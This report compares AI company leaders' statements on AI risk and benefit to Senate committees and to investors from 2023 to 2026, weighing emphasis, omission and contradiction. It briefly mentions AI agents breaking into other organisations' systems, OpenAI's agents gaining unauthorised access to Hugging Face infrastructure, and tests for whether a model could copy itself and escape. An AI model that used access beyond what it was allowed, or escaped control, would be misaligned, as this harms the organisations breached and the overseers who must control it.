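# What AI Company Leaders Tell Different Audiences About AI's Risks and Benefits

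## What is being compared, and what would count as a contradiction?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Since 2023, their leaders have warned of catastrophic risk, the possibility of mass harm from AI through misuse or through systems that escape human control. They have also made abundance claims, which are statements that AI will bring very large gains in health, science or wealth. The same person often makes both kinds of statement within a year, to audiences as different as a Senate committee and the buyers of a share offering.

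In October 2026, American lawmakers complained that AI executives alternate between predicting prosperity and doom, sometimes in a single appearance, as Curi reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026). Someone with mixed views will sound mixed, so the complaint may only be about tone. Whether it is about honesty depends on who said what to whom, when, and in answer to which question.

### The speakers and their audiences

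Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Time's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* quoted this alongside his rivals' views in early 2025. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and said that if it doesn't, things will go "really, really great".

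Two of Google's leaders describe AI's risks differently. Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and is chief scientist at Alphabet, Google's parent. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems. Hassabis called these incidents "early warning shots" in Dublin that October, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, said in Paris in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Time counted him among the leaders who avoid talk of existential risk, the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

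Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. In February 2026 it became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which sold shares to the public that June, as UA.News reports in *The Tesla-SpaceX Merger*. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and holds more than half of the voting power, according to International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger*. In February 2025 he put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%.

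These men need something from each audience. Legislators can require tests or licences, and they can also help a company, for instance by overriding stricter state laws. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has said that OpenAI ultimately wants to block the states from regulating. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has engaged with both parties, the administration and statehouses across the country.

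Investors supply large amounts of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI, which has not yet listed, has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, more than its sales would cover at their recent rate. Its annualised revenue, roughly its recent sales projected over a year, was $50 billion at the end of November, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

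Customers supply the revenue. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, as Moran noted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). But its share offering raised more than twice that nine-month revenue in one day.

Researchers who study how to keep AI systems under human control give a company labour that is hard to replace. They also give it legitimacy, because outsiders may infer from their presence that the company takes the danger seriously. Their departures suggest the opposite. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, quit in September 2026 and publicly posted a call for a pause in development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), the companies saw even that post as an opportunity to highlight their safety efforts.

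### Emphasis, omission and contradiction

Suppose a chief executive believes that AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and a 90% chance of going very well. She tells a conference of doctors that AI could cure most cancers, then tells a Senate committee that her industry could cause a catastrophe and needs oversight. This is a difference of emphasis, because each audience hears a different part of one consistent view and neither comes away believing anything she thinks is false.

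Amodei's view, as Axios reported it in 2024, is conditional in this way. A speaker who drops the "if" and tells the doctors that the cures are coming has overstated her confidence. That probably matters little in a conference talk, since most people discount an executive's promises by at least that much, but it matters more when the listeners are about to risk money on the promise.

Suppose the same executive meets investors, and one of them asks what could do the company the most damage. She names chip prices, competitors and copyright suits, which are all real dangers to the business. But she privately thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster, and the investors leave believing that a lost lawsuit is about the worst that could happen. This is a misleading omission: what she said is true, but what she left out gave her audience a false belief. She didn't tell the doctors about the 10% either,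 but no doctor took her talk on cancer for a survey of dangers, whereas the investor had asked for one.

Of the possible verdicts this is the hardest to reach, because it turns on what the audience already knew. Investors who had read about her Senate testimony over breakfast would have filled the gap for themselves. (Securities law and moral philosophy each have their own tests for when silence deceives.)

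A contradiction is a pair of statements on the same question, made at about the same time, that cannot both be true or cannot both be sincerely held. An executive who tells senators that the chance of disaster is 10%, and tells investors in the same month that it is negligible, cannot believe both. Statements about policy can also contradict each other, as when an executive asks a committee for a licensing law and tells a trade audience that same week that she opposes licensing. A contradiction does not show which audience heard the truth, since the first executive may have understated the danger to the investors or overstated it to the senators.

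Much public criticism concerns a mismatch between words and conduct rather than between two statements. In CNN's *Forget about the AI apocalypse. The real dangers are already here* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender asked why executives who honestly believe that AI could cause human extinction don't just stop. The question is fair, but building a technology does not contradict calling it dangerous. Amodei has offered a reason for doing both. He argues that building too fast risks humanity losing control, but that if "we don't build fast enough", as he told Time's readers and others in early 2025, authoritarian countries could win. That reason may be bad or suspiciously convenient, so conduct still bears on whether the warnings are sincere, but it is less direct evidence than two statements that cannot both be true.

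Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Time it was odd that some leaders expect AI to be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems in ways nobody had thought of, yet not brilliant enough to escape whatever constraints people devise. The claims that AI will solve such problems and that people will be able to control it are about different things, so they do not contradict each other under the definition above. They may still rest on incompatible assumptions about how capable the system will be, and a speaker who makes each claim to a different audience never has to reconcile them.

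### Matched comparison

Telling these cases apart requires a matched comparison of statements that one person made to two audiences, on the same question and in the same period. If only the audience differs, it is the most likely explanation for any difference between the statements.

Comparing each person's statements only with their own would miss a company that tailors its message by choosing who speaks. When Hassabis talks of warning shots and Pichai of missing out, neither has contradicted himself, and they may simply disagree. But a company could, in principle, send a worried executive to the safety summit and an optimistic one to the earnings call.

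Many comparisons between statements made at different times are unreliable because the speaker may have changed their mind. In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*). In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and gave the remaining safety work as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Given the dates, these statements look more like a change of plan than one story for investors and another for the worried public. OpenAI had reason to change its plan, because its own agents had by then gained unauthorised access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure (Rai, *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*).

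OpenAI has used this defence. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that a recent jump in capabilities had prompted the company to "revisit past assumptions", as Curi and Fried reported in *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (2026). Any company can claim to have changed its mind, and the claim is hard to check from a single statement. But a company that really has changed its mind should tell every audience at roughly the same time. If it tells senators its new view in September and never tells investors, timing is a poor excuse for the difference.

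There is no fixed rule for how close in time two statements must be for a fair comparison. Statements made a few months apart in 2023 are probably close enough. But by June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah. At that pace, statements made in spring and autumn may describe quite different systems.

A comparison also fails when the two statements answer different questions. In a 2026 podcast interview, Pichai discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human help. He said that the industry is "pretty far from the end state of RSI", but also that loops of this kind already run, alongside human researchers, in various aspects of model development. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* printed the two remarks one after the other, and together they are consistent,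 because parts of the process can begin long before it is complete. If one remark were quoted to a legislator and the other to a shareholder, Pichai would appear to have reversed himself. Similarly, a leader could call the risk of disaster "negligible" for the next product and put it at "10%" for the century without contradiction.

The last difficulty is that statements made to one audience also reach others, since investors watch public hearings and regulators watch share offerings. On the day Anthropic listed, the company published a message from Amodei that named misuse, economic disruption and the possible loss of control over AI systems. He promised to take as long as necessary over safety and wrote that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His readers surely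 included new shareholders, but also officials, journalists and Anthropic's own staff, so it would be a mistake to treat the message only as something he tells investors.

A speaker who expects other audiences to hear has a motive to give everyone the same message, so agreement between two public statements is weaker evidence of candour than it seems. A conflict between them is stronger evidence against candour than it seems, because the speaker knew that anyone could compare them.

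### How good is the record?

The best evidence is a transcript or a filing, because it records the exact words, the date and the occasion. People can also face legal penalties for knowingly making false statements in sworn testimony or in a prospectus, the document a company files with the securities regulator before it sells shares to the public (called Form S-1 in the United States). A news report that quotes a recorded speech is nearly as good if someone can check the recording.

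A leaked document ranks below these. It also preserves the exact words, but the leaker chose what to release, and the missing pages may change the meaning.

Recollections are weaker evidence still, and their weight depends largely on whether the witness is named. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, told Curi and Fried that OpenAI had "been playing games" with lawmakers and had backed out of testifying at a hearing. Because he is named, his reputation is at stake, and readers can take into account that he has proposed laws to contain the industry's systems. Lehane replied that OpenAI had engaged "constructively and proactively" in dozens of meetings.

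Anonymous recollection ranks last as evidence because outsiders can't judge the witness's interests. One unnamed official told Curi that Anthropic was "hiding the ball". The official complained that Amodei had attended a gathering with President Trump in late September 2026 without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews. Calling Amodei's silence a misleading omission would require knowing what he knew that day and what the officials took his silence to mean, and an anonymous complaint doesn't establish either.

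This ranking favors hearings and prospectuses because they leave the firmest record, but the problem of overhearing is also greatest there, since executives speak with the most care and the widest audience in mind. If a leader does tell investors something he would not tell a senator, he most likely does so in a private meeting, which the public learns about only if someone leaks it or later recalls it.

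### The suspicion

This report tests the suspicion that AI company leaders warn lawmakers about the technology's risks while promising investors its benefits. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Within weeks, CNN suggested that regulators might be the "real intended audience" for such warnings. Bender interpreted the executives' message as saying that the technology is very dangerous and that only they know how to control it. Gary Marcus, a researcher who had testified to Congress beside Altman, thought the motives were mixed and some of the worry was genuine. Microsoft, whose chief technology officer had also signed, replied that it was optimistic about AI and had consistently believed that such technology must be used responsibly.

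By 2026 some critics suspected instead that the warnings were meant for investors, since saying that a product could threaten humanity implies that it is powerful. Marcus now said that the talk of a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic struck him as "pre-IPO marketing", Daily Sabah reported, and experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times thought that a cautious image might help companies about to go public. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

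If the older suspicion is right, the record should show leaders playing down the danger or leaving it out when they speak to shareholders rather than senators. If the newer one is right, it should show them describing the danger to shareholders too.

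## What did AI leaders tell Congress in 2023?

In 2023 Altman and Amodei both asked Congress to regulate companies like their own, but each was vaguer with senators about the possibility that AI might destroy humanity than in words he had published or signed. They testified under oath, Altman in May and Amodei in July, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which had begun a series of hearings on how to write rules for AI. Their vagueness matters because the older suspicion that executives alarm lawmakers and reassure investors assumes that lawmakers heard something alarming.

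### Altman's opening statement

Altman testified before Congress for the first time on 16 May. The Express Tribune had reported that he would attend a dinner for members of the House of Representatives the night before, so some legislators were due to hear from him privately first.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT, as Fortune (2023) reported. He then listed harms he could already see, such as housing discrimination and voice-cloning fraud. He said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was millions of workers losing their jobs, and he raised this again when he questioned Altman.

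Altman's opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), was much more specific about benefits than about risks. He hoped that OpenAI's tools would one day help to address climate change and cure cancer, though he conceded that current systems couldn't. He expected "fantastic jobs" and described how Be My Eyes, a service for people with impaired sight, was using GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He said the benefits of the tools released so far "vastly outweigh the risks". He called the risks of AI serious and said that government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful, but he didn't name any of those risks. His written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), also began with AI's "tremendous possibilities for humanity".

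Altman was more forthcoming about rules. He suggested that the government might require companies to hold licences and pass tests before they develop or release models above some threshold of capability. Dick Durbin, chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, said he couldn't recall large corporations ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman asked for more regulation than IBM, the other company at the hearing. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and told Senator Lindsey Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary.

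### The line from 2015

During questioning, Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare in the long term. He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

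This is a strange reading of the line, since mass unemployment would not ordinarily end humanity, and Altman could have said so briefly.

Altman answered only the part about jobs. He expected a significant impact but said it was very hard to predict what form it would take, and he thought the jobs of the future would be better. He told senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He acknowledged that it would automate some jobs entirely, and said that reducing the harm would fall mostly to government. He did not correct the senator's reading of the 2015 line or say what his nightmare was. It was fair to call GPT-4 a tool, but the 2015 line was about superhuman machines, and his answer was about a product already on sale.

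Blumenthal put the same questions to the other two witnesses. Montgomery talked about retraining workers. Gary Marcus said that AI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He added, though he wasn't sure the rules allowed it, that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. He said Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is" and that he thought it was relevant to find out.

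Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways, and that he and his colleagues had started OpenAI because of that fear. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said, and OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent it. Blumenthal thanked him and said he hoped the rest of the industry would also come to talk. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, spoke next, and neither senator asked how the technology might go wrong or how badly.

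"Significant harm to the world" could mean human extinction or a bad recession. Anyone who had accepted Blumenthal's interpretation now knew that Altman worried about more than jobs, but still didn't know whether he had meant the 2015 line literally.

The exchange comes close to a misleading omission, because Blumenthal had asked for Altman's worst fear and Altman's first answer left it out. In Altman's favour, the question had two parts, the senator had offered his reading of Altman's line only as a guess, and the full line was now on the record for anyone to interpret. Altman's second answer also repaired some of the damage. But he never said that the senator had misunderstood him, even when Marcus gave him the chance.

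Blumenthal may not have been misled. Late in the hearing he said that he had talked to Altman privately and that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". Senators who had not had that conversation had less information.

Altman's phrase was repeated more widely than its context. Durbin repeated it later in the same hearing as an example of memorable language. In July Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, quoted Altman to the same subcommittee, but said "terribly wrong" instead of "quite wrong".

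### Licences for systems that did not exist yet

Altman revealed more in his answers about law than in his answer about nightmares. Graham proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and Altman agreed with both powers. When Peter Welch of Vermont compared an AI licence to the licence for a nuclear reactor, Altman called it "a great analogy". He also wanted the United States to lead on international standards, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. These nuclear comparisons suggest that he thought the worst case was very bad, even if he didn't describe it.

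Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, deliberately or not, "to kill all of us", and asked each of them for two or three reforms. Altman proposed an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, a set of safety tests, and independent audits. He said the tests should focus on Kennedy's hypothesis, for example by checking whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". This answer addressed the idea of mass death far more directly than anything he had told Blumenthal, although it was Kennedy who had raised the idea.

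Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough to cover such a versatile tool. She pointed out that requiring labels on generated images, as Altman had just recommended, would not need a licensing scheme. Altman agreed. He told her that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect, rather than for "what these models are capable of today". He wasn't sure how long it would take to get to AGI.

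So the strictest rule that Altman requested would have applied to later products, not the ChatGPT of 2023. He could have requested it because it was easy for OpenAI to accept, or because he honestly believed that GPT-4 was fairly safe and that its successors might not be.

Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman on which models the heaviest rules should cover. Altman said the easiest test was the amount of computing used to train a model, but he preferred to define dangerous capabilities. When Ossoff insisted on examples, Altman named the ability to manipulate what people believe or do and the ability to help create "novel biological agents". He didn't want the heaviest rules to reach small companies, open-source projects or independent researchers. He told Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. In the same answer, he warned that regulation could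 slow American industry enough for China to move faster. When he next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that American AI efforts must not be "slowed down" by ill-considered rules, according to Fortune (2025).

Hawley asked about an open letter, signed by Musk and many others, that called for a six-month pause. Marcus, who had also signed it, said the pause would apply only to systems more advanced than GPT-4. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He thought a pause of fixed length was the wrong idea, and that safety standards and audits mattered more. He expected that OpenAI would one day have to stop because it had found something it didn't understand, but he had seen nothing yet that would make training the next model too dangerous.

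By then Hawley had been keeping a list of the risks of generative AI "even in its current form": lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour, manipulated opinions and degraded elections. He asked whether he had missed anything, then went on to the open letter before anyone could answer. The list left out extinction because his wording excluded future systems, but it reflected most of the hearing. Altman had said shortly before that the discussion had mostly been about current risks, which he thought appropriate. He added that they should also discuss more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Marcus, sitting beside him, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about those fears was physically apparent.

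### The extinction statement

Two weeks later, on 30 May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. So did Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies how people can keep control of AI.

The two statements were made two weeks apart, close enough for a matched comparison. A change of mind does not easily explain the gap between "significant harm to the world" and "extinction", particularly for someone who had written about threats to humanity's existence eight years earlier. A more charitable explanation is that signing a prepared sentence is easier than describing the end of the world to a senator in person. The statements don't contradict each other, since extinction would be significant harm, but the one made to the public was plainer.

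Legislators also saw the signatories' statement in the news, and CNN suspected that they were its real audience. If so, the signatories used the press to reach them with the word "extinction". Altman had passed up a chance to say it directly to a senator who had practically asked.

### Amodei's three time scales

Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July, together with Bengio and Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) first addressed a question critics were asking the whole industry, which was why anyone would build a technology with such severe risks. He answered that its benefits would be profound if companies could control the risks, and that American restraint would only hand the technology to adversaries. He also argued that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the capabilities frontier (the level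 of the most capable existing models) is well placed to develop them. The benefits he named were faster treatments for diseases such as cancer, cheaper energy, better education and more efficient government, some of them within "the next few years".

He then sorted the risks by when they would arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias, privacy violations, copyright disputes and misinformation, were already present or soon would be. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it to cause large-scale destruction. Long-term risks involved increasingly autonomous systems. At the extreme, he wrote, a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards could threaten "humanity as a whole", which he called existential risk.

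Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks, above all in biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts, studying whether AI could help someone through the difficult steps of making a biological weapon. Some of those steps require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, which has helped to prevent attacks. Amodei said the systems of 2023 could supply some of this knowledge, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same pace, he saw a substantial risk that systems would supply all of it within two to three years, unless companies and governments put safeguards in place.

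He measured progress by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, the speed of those chips, and the efficiency of the algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year. Together, these rates imply growth by a factor of about 6 to 20 in one year, and about 30 to 8,000 over two to three years.

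Even the low end of that range is a large increase in what goes into a system, but it does not measure how many steps of weapons production the system will be able to carry out. For evidence connecting the two, senators had to rely on a study that Amodei described only "at a very coarse level of detail". He had a good reason, since publishing the details could help an attacker, and he offered to brief any senator privately. He said the officials he had already briefed all found the results disquieting. Still, nobody could check the most alarming claim of the hearing from the public record.

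The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-108* shows that Amodei's opening remarks differed from his written testimony in two places. When he spoke, he left out the forecast's condition about safeguards, which made the warning sound more certain. He also left out his written statement that rigorous safety standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Few chief executives volunteer that a law they support may have to slow their own business, and anyone who heard only his opening remarks missed it. He may have cut both passages just to save time.

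His policy requests came in three groups:

- Secure the supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the servers that store finished models, so that rivals and criminals cannot obtain either. Companies such as Anthropic should have to meet stringent cybersecurity standards.
- Require new models to pass rigorous safety tests during development and again before release. National security risks would come first, and the tests could also measure whether an autonomous system is able to escape control.
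- Pay for the science of testing, which he considered far less mature for AI than for cars or aeroplanes. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the agency to oversee it.

Altman had asked for an agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Amodei asked for tests that a model would have to pass, and was less concerned with who could punish companies. Either plan would have bound Amodei's company, Anthropic, more tightly than the voluntary commitments it and six other AI companies had made at the White House the previous Friday.

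### Extinction in Amodei's testimony

Neither Amodei's written testimony nor his opening statement contains the word "extinction" or a probability of disaster. He came closest to a judgement when he wrote that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" but were "at least potentially real".

Amodei did mention the statement of 30 May. He said its signatories had emphasised that "these risks are a challenge humanity should not neglect", which is a mild paraphrase of a sentence about extinction. His testimony linked to the original, but a reader who didn't open the link would have learned only that he had signed a statement about long-term challenges.

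His account of the timing also changed during the day. In writing, he had called the long-term risks "abstract and distant". Under questioning, he told Blumenthal that the risks from truly autonomous systems were more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that", and he worried about whether countermeasures would be ready in time. He later repeated the estimate to Hawley as an argument for moving chip factories to the United States faster. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless "distant" meant far from ordinary policymaking.

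The two academics, Bengio and Russell, were blunter. Bengio listed "loss of control of superhuman AIs" among the dangers and said that human-level AI might arrive within a few years or a few decades. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, though he didn't say how likely it was to begin with. Russell told the senators that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival.

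In May, Blumenthal had wondered whether a threat to humanity's existence meant unemployment, but in July he talked about an AI that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own". In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended the witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risk.

### Did legislators hear the strongest version?

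Altman did not volunteer the strongest version of his view of AI's risks, which he had written in 2015. A senator raised it and suggested a softer reading, which Altman did not correct. Altman's licensing proposal makes more sense if he still held the 2015 view, but he did not explain that connection to the senators.

Amodei gave the subcommittee a specific and frightening forecast about biological misuse, including a date, but he was restrained about existential risk, which he called "at least potentially real." That phrase would be a very weak description of the odds that Axios attributed to him in 2024, though the later figure doesn't establish what he believed in July 2023. He openly told the subcommittee that he was setting long-term risks aside because they were hard to make policy about, and that work on nearer dangers would serve as practice for them. Because he said this, the senators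 could ask about the long-term risks, and Blumenthal did.

This doesn't fit well with the theory that executives save their most frightening language for lawmakers. Altman had a good chance to scare the Senate into action when the subcommittee chairman read out Altman's own prediction of doom, but he talked about jobs. He may have feared sounding like a crank, and Amodei's remark about science fiction suggests that Amodei had the same worry. Or Altman may have wanted licensing without a panic that could lead to stricter rules. Either man may have been franker in private, at the House dinner or in the briefings that Amodei offered, but there are no public transcripts of those conversations.

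| What each man told the subcommittee | Altman, 16 May 2023 | Amodei, 25 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Did not take up the subject when Blumenthal quoted his 2015 line; feared "significant harm to the world" | Called existential risk "at least potentially real"; gave no probability in his written testimony or opening statement |
| Misuse | Worried about manipulation and election disinformation; would license models that can help to create biological agents | Saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks |
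| Jobs | Some will disappear entirely, but future jobs will be better | Mentioned in passing as a concern that will take different forms over time |
| Benefits | Possible help with cancer and climate change; better jobs; economic growth | Faster medical treatments, cheaper energy, better education, more efficient government |
| Rules requested | A licensing agency, safety tests, independent audits, international standards | A secure supply chain, mandatory tests before release, public money for the science of testing |

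## What did the same leaders tell investors and customers in 2023?

Investors heard some of the bluntest warnings of 2023. In January, Altman told a venture-capital audience that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". In October, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25% on a podcast whose host invests in software companies. Neither man was pitching to his listeners. The record of companies raising money or selling products better fits the suspicion that leaders play down AI's risks when speaking to investors and customers, but that record is thin. It consists of extracts from one leaked fundraising deck, a press release and two conferences.

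### Anthropic's fundraising deck

In April 2023, the technology news site TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's pitch deck, the slides a start-up shows to potential investors. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), which summarised TechCrunch's story, Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years, compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen major industries.

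Anthropic planned to build a model called Claude-Next over the following 18 months. It expected the model to be ten times as powerful as existing AI and to cost a billion dollars. Training it would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations, on "tens of thousands" of specialised chips. Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, could perform about 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak, so it would have needed about 105 days at that speed to do the training.

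Anthropic also told investors that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. AIwire gives no reason why the lead would last. Presumably the best models would earn the most money, which would pay for even better ones.

A lead that competitors can't close gives investors a good reason to invest early, since a fund that backs the wrong company won't get another chance. But a senator might have read the same sentence as a forecast that a few private companies would permanently control the tools that run much of the economy.

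Anthropic wasn't alone in thinking this way. Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run "just because they got started first". VentureBeat quoted the email in an article about the deck. It also noted that Hassabis had urged more caution in January, when he told Time he would "advocate not moving fast and breaking things". DeepMind was then holding back its own chatbot, Sparrow, though it was considering a limited release that year.

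VentureBeat thought the deck might shock people who knew Anthropic as an "AI safety and research" company. But it pointed out that Amodei had said in 2021 that he saw many ways for the company's work to create commercial value, so he had not hidden the wish to make money. What the deck added was the scale of the ambition. (Whether Anthropic had also promised researchers that it would not push the capabilities frontier is a separate dispute.)

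The extracts don't show whether Anthropic warned investors about catastrophic risk, because TechCrunch may have left out a slide about it. Anthropic's pitch did mention smaller harms, as a weakness of a competitor's product. It claimed that constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, made Claude less harmful and easier to steer than ChatGPT.

The deck's timeline also matches Amodei's Senate testimony. His July warning about biological weapons covered the next two to three years, a period ending between mid-2025 and mid-2026. According to the deck, that is also when the leading companies would gain a permanent lead. Amodei seems to have had one forecast of very fast progress, which his company presented to investors as an opportunity and he presented to senators as a danger. If he had invented the danger for the Senate, or the progress for investors,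 the dates would probably not match so well.

### The press release

In May, Anthropic announced it had raised $450 million, up from the $300 million it had reportedly sought. Its backers included Google and the venture arm of Salesforce, a business software company. Amodei promised "reliable AI services" that would help businesses and consumers. The company said it would expand its products, support businesses that deployed Claude responsibly and do more safety research. It also described a feature that let customers submit hundreds of pages of text at once.

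Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, which led the investment, wrote that the response to Anthropic's work hinted at AI's potential for "unlocking a new paradigm of flourishing in our society". The announcement mentions research on the risks of AI but doesn't name any catastrophe. It also leaves out Claude-Next, the automation of the economy and the lead that nobody could close.

Someone who knew Anthropic only from this announcement would have thought it was a careful maker of office software with a research department attached. The omissions could fairly be called misleading, except that everything Anthropic left out had been in the press since April. People also don't expect a press release about funding to include a theory of who will dominate the economy. On balance this is a difference of emphasis, though that judgment depends partly on the deck having been leaked.

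The company told the public less than it told investors about how powerful it expected its models to become, which is information a worried citizen would want. This is unexpected because the older suspicion is that companies hide the danger from investors.

### Musk's pause and Musk's company

Musk signed the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and he founded xAI the same year. By early November, xAI had unveiled a chatbot called Grok, which Musk promoted for its sarcasm and its live access to posts on X, his social network. Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents* listed the launch among that week's news.

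Launching Grok in November didn't contradict the letter, which asked developers to stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for six months. A pause that began in March would have ended in September. Musk may still have been hypocritical if he wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up. He may also have thought that AI was dangerous and that he would handle it better than they would, which is a common belief among people who start AI companies. Founding a company doesn't show whether he described the danger differently to his investors.

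### Altman and the venture capitalists

In January 2023, Altman gave an interview at an event run by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. StrictlyVC's transcript, *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), includes an audience question about the best and worst cases for AI.

Altman found the best case hard to imagine. He talked about discovering more in one year than humanity had in 70,000, sending probes throughout the universe and enjoying "unbelievable abundance". He said it was so good that anyone who described it would sound crazy. He also thought it was important to mention the bad case, which he said was "lights out for all of us". Soon afterwards, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023), an article in Fortune, repeated the phrase in its headline, where the public could read it.

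He softened this a little by saying that, in the short term, he was more worried about accidental misuse than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He thought traditional AI safety thinkers revealed more about themselves than they meant to when they described what an AGI would be like. Still, he said it was impossible to overstate the importance of work on safety and alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend), and he wanted to see much more of it.

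He also denied that work on alignment competes with work on capabilities. He called them "almost the same thing", because progress on capabilities had helped OpenAI make its systems safer, and progress on safety had helped make them more capable. He expected deep learning, the method behind modern AI, to solve the problems in both.

Altman's message to the venture capitalists, that safety and capability come from the same research, is comforting for an investor because it implies that money spent on making a product better also makes it safer. Amodei was less sure that safety would come so easily. That August he told the Dwarkesh Podcast, a technical interview programme, that alignment and values are "not guaranteed to emerge with scale". He explained that a model learns to predict the world and that its job is "facts not values", so learning to predict doesn't determine what values it should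 have. Both claims can be true, because Altman was talking about research in general rather than size alone.

Another member of the audience asked how Altman thought about safety in areas such as autonomous vehicles. He answered that people had spent seven or eight decades learning how to engineer safe systems, and that much of this knowledge would carry over to narrow uses of AI. But he considered AGI "really different" because the stakes were so high and irreversible situations were so easy to imagine.

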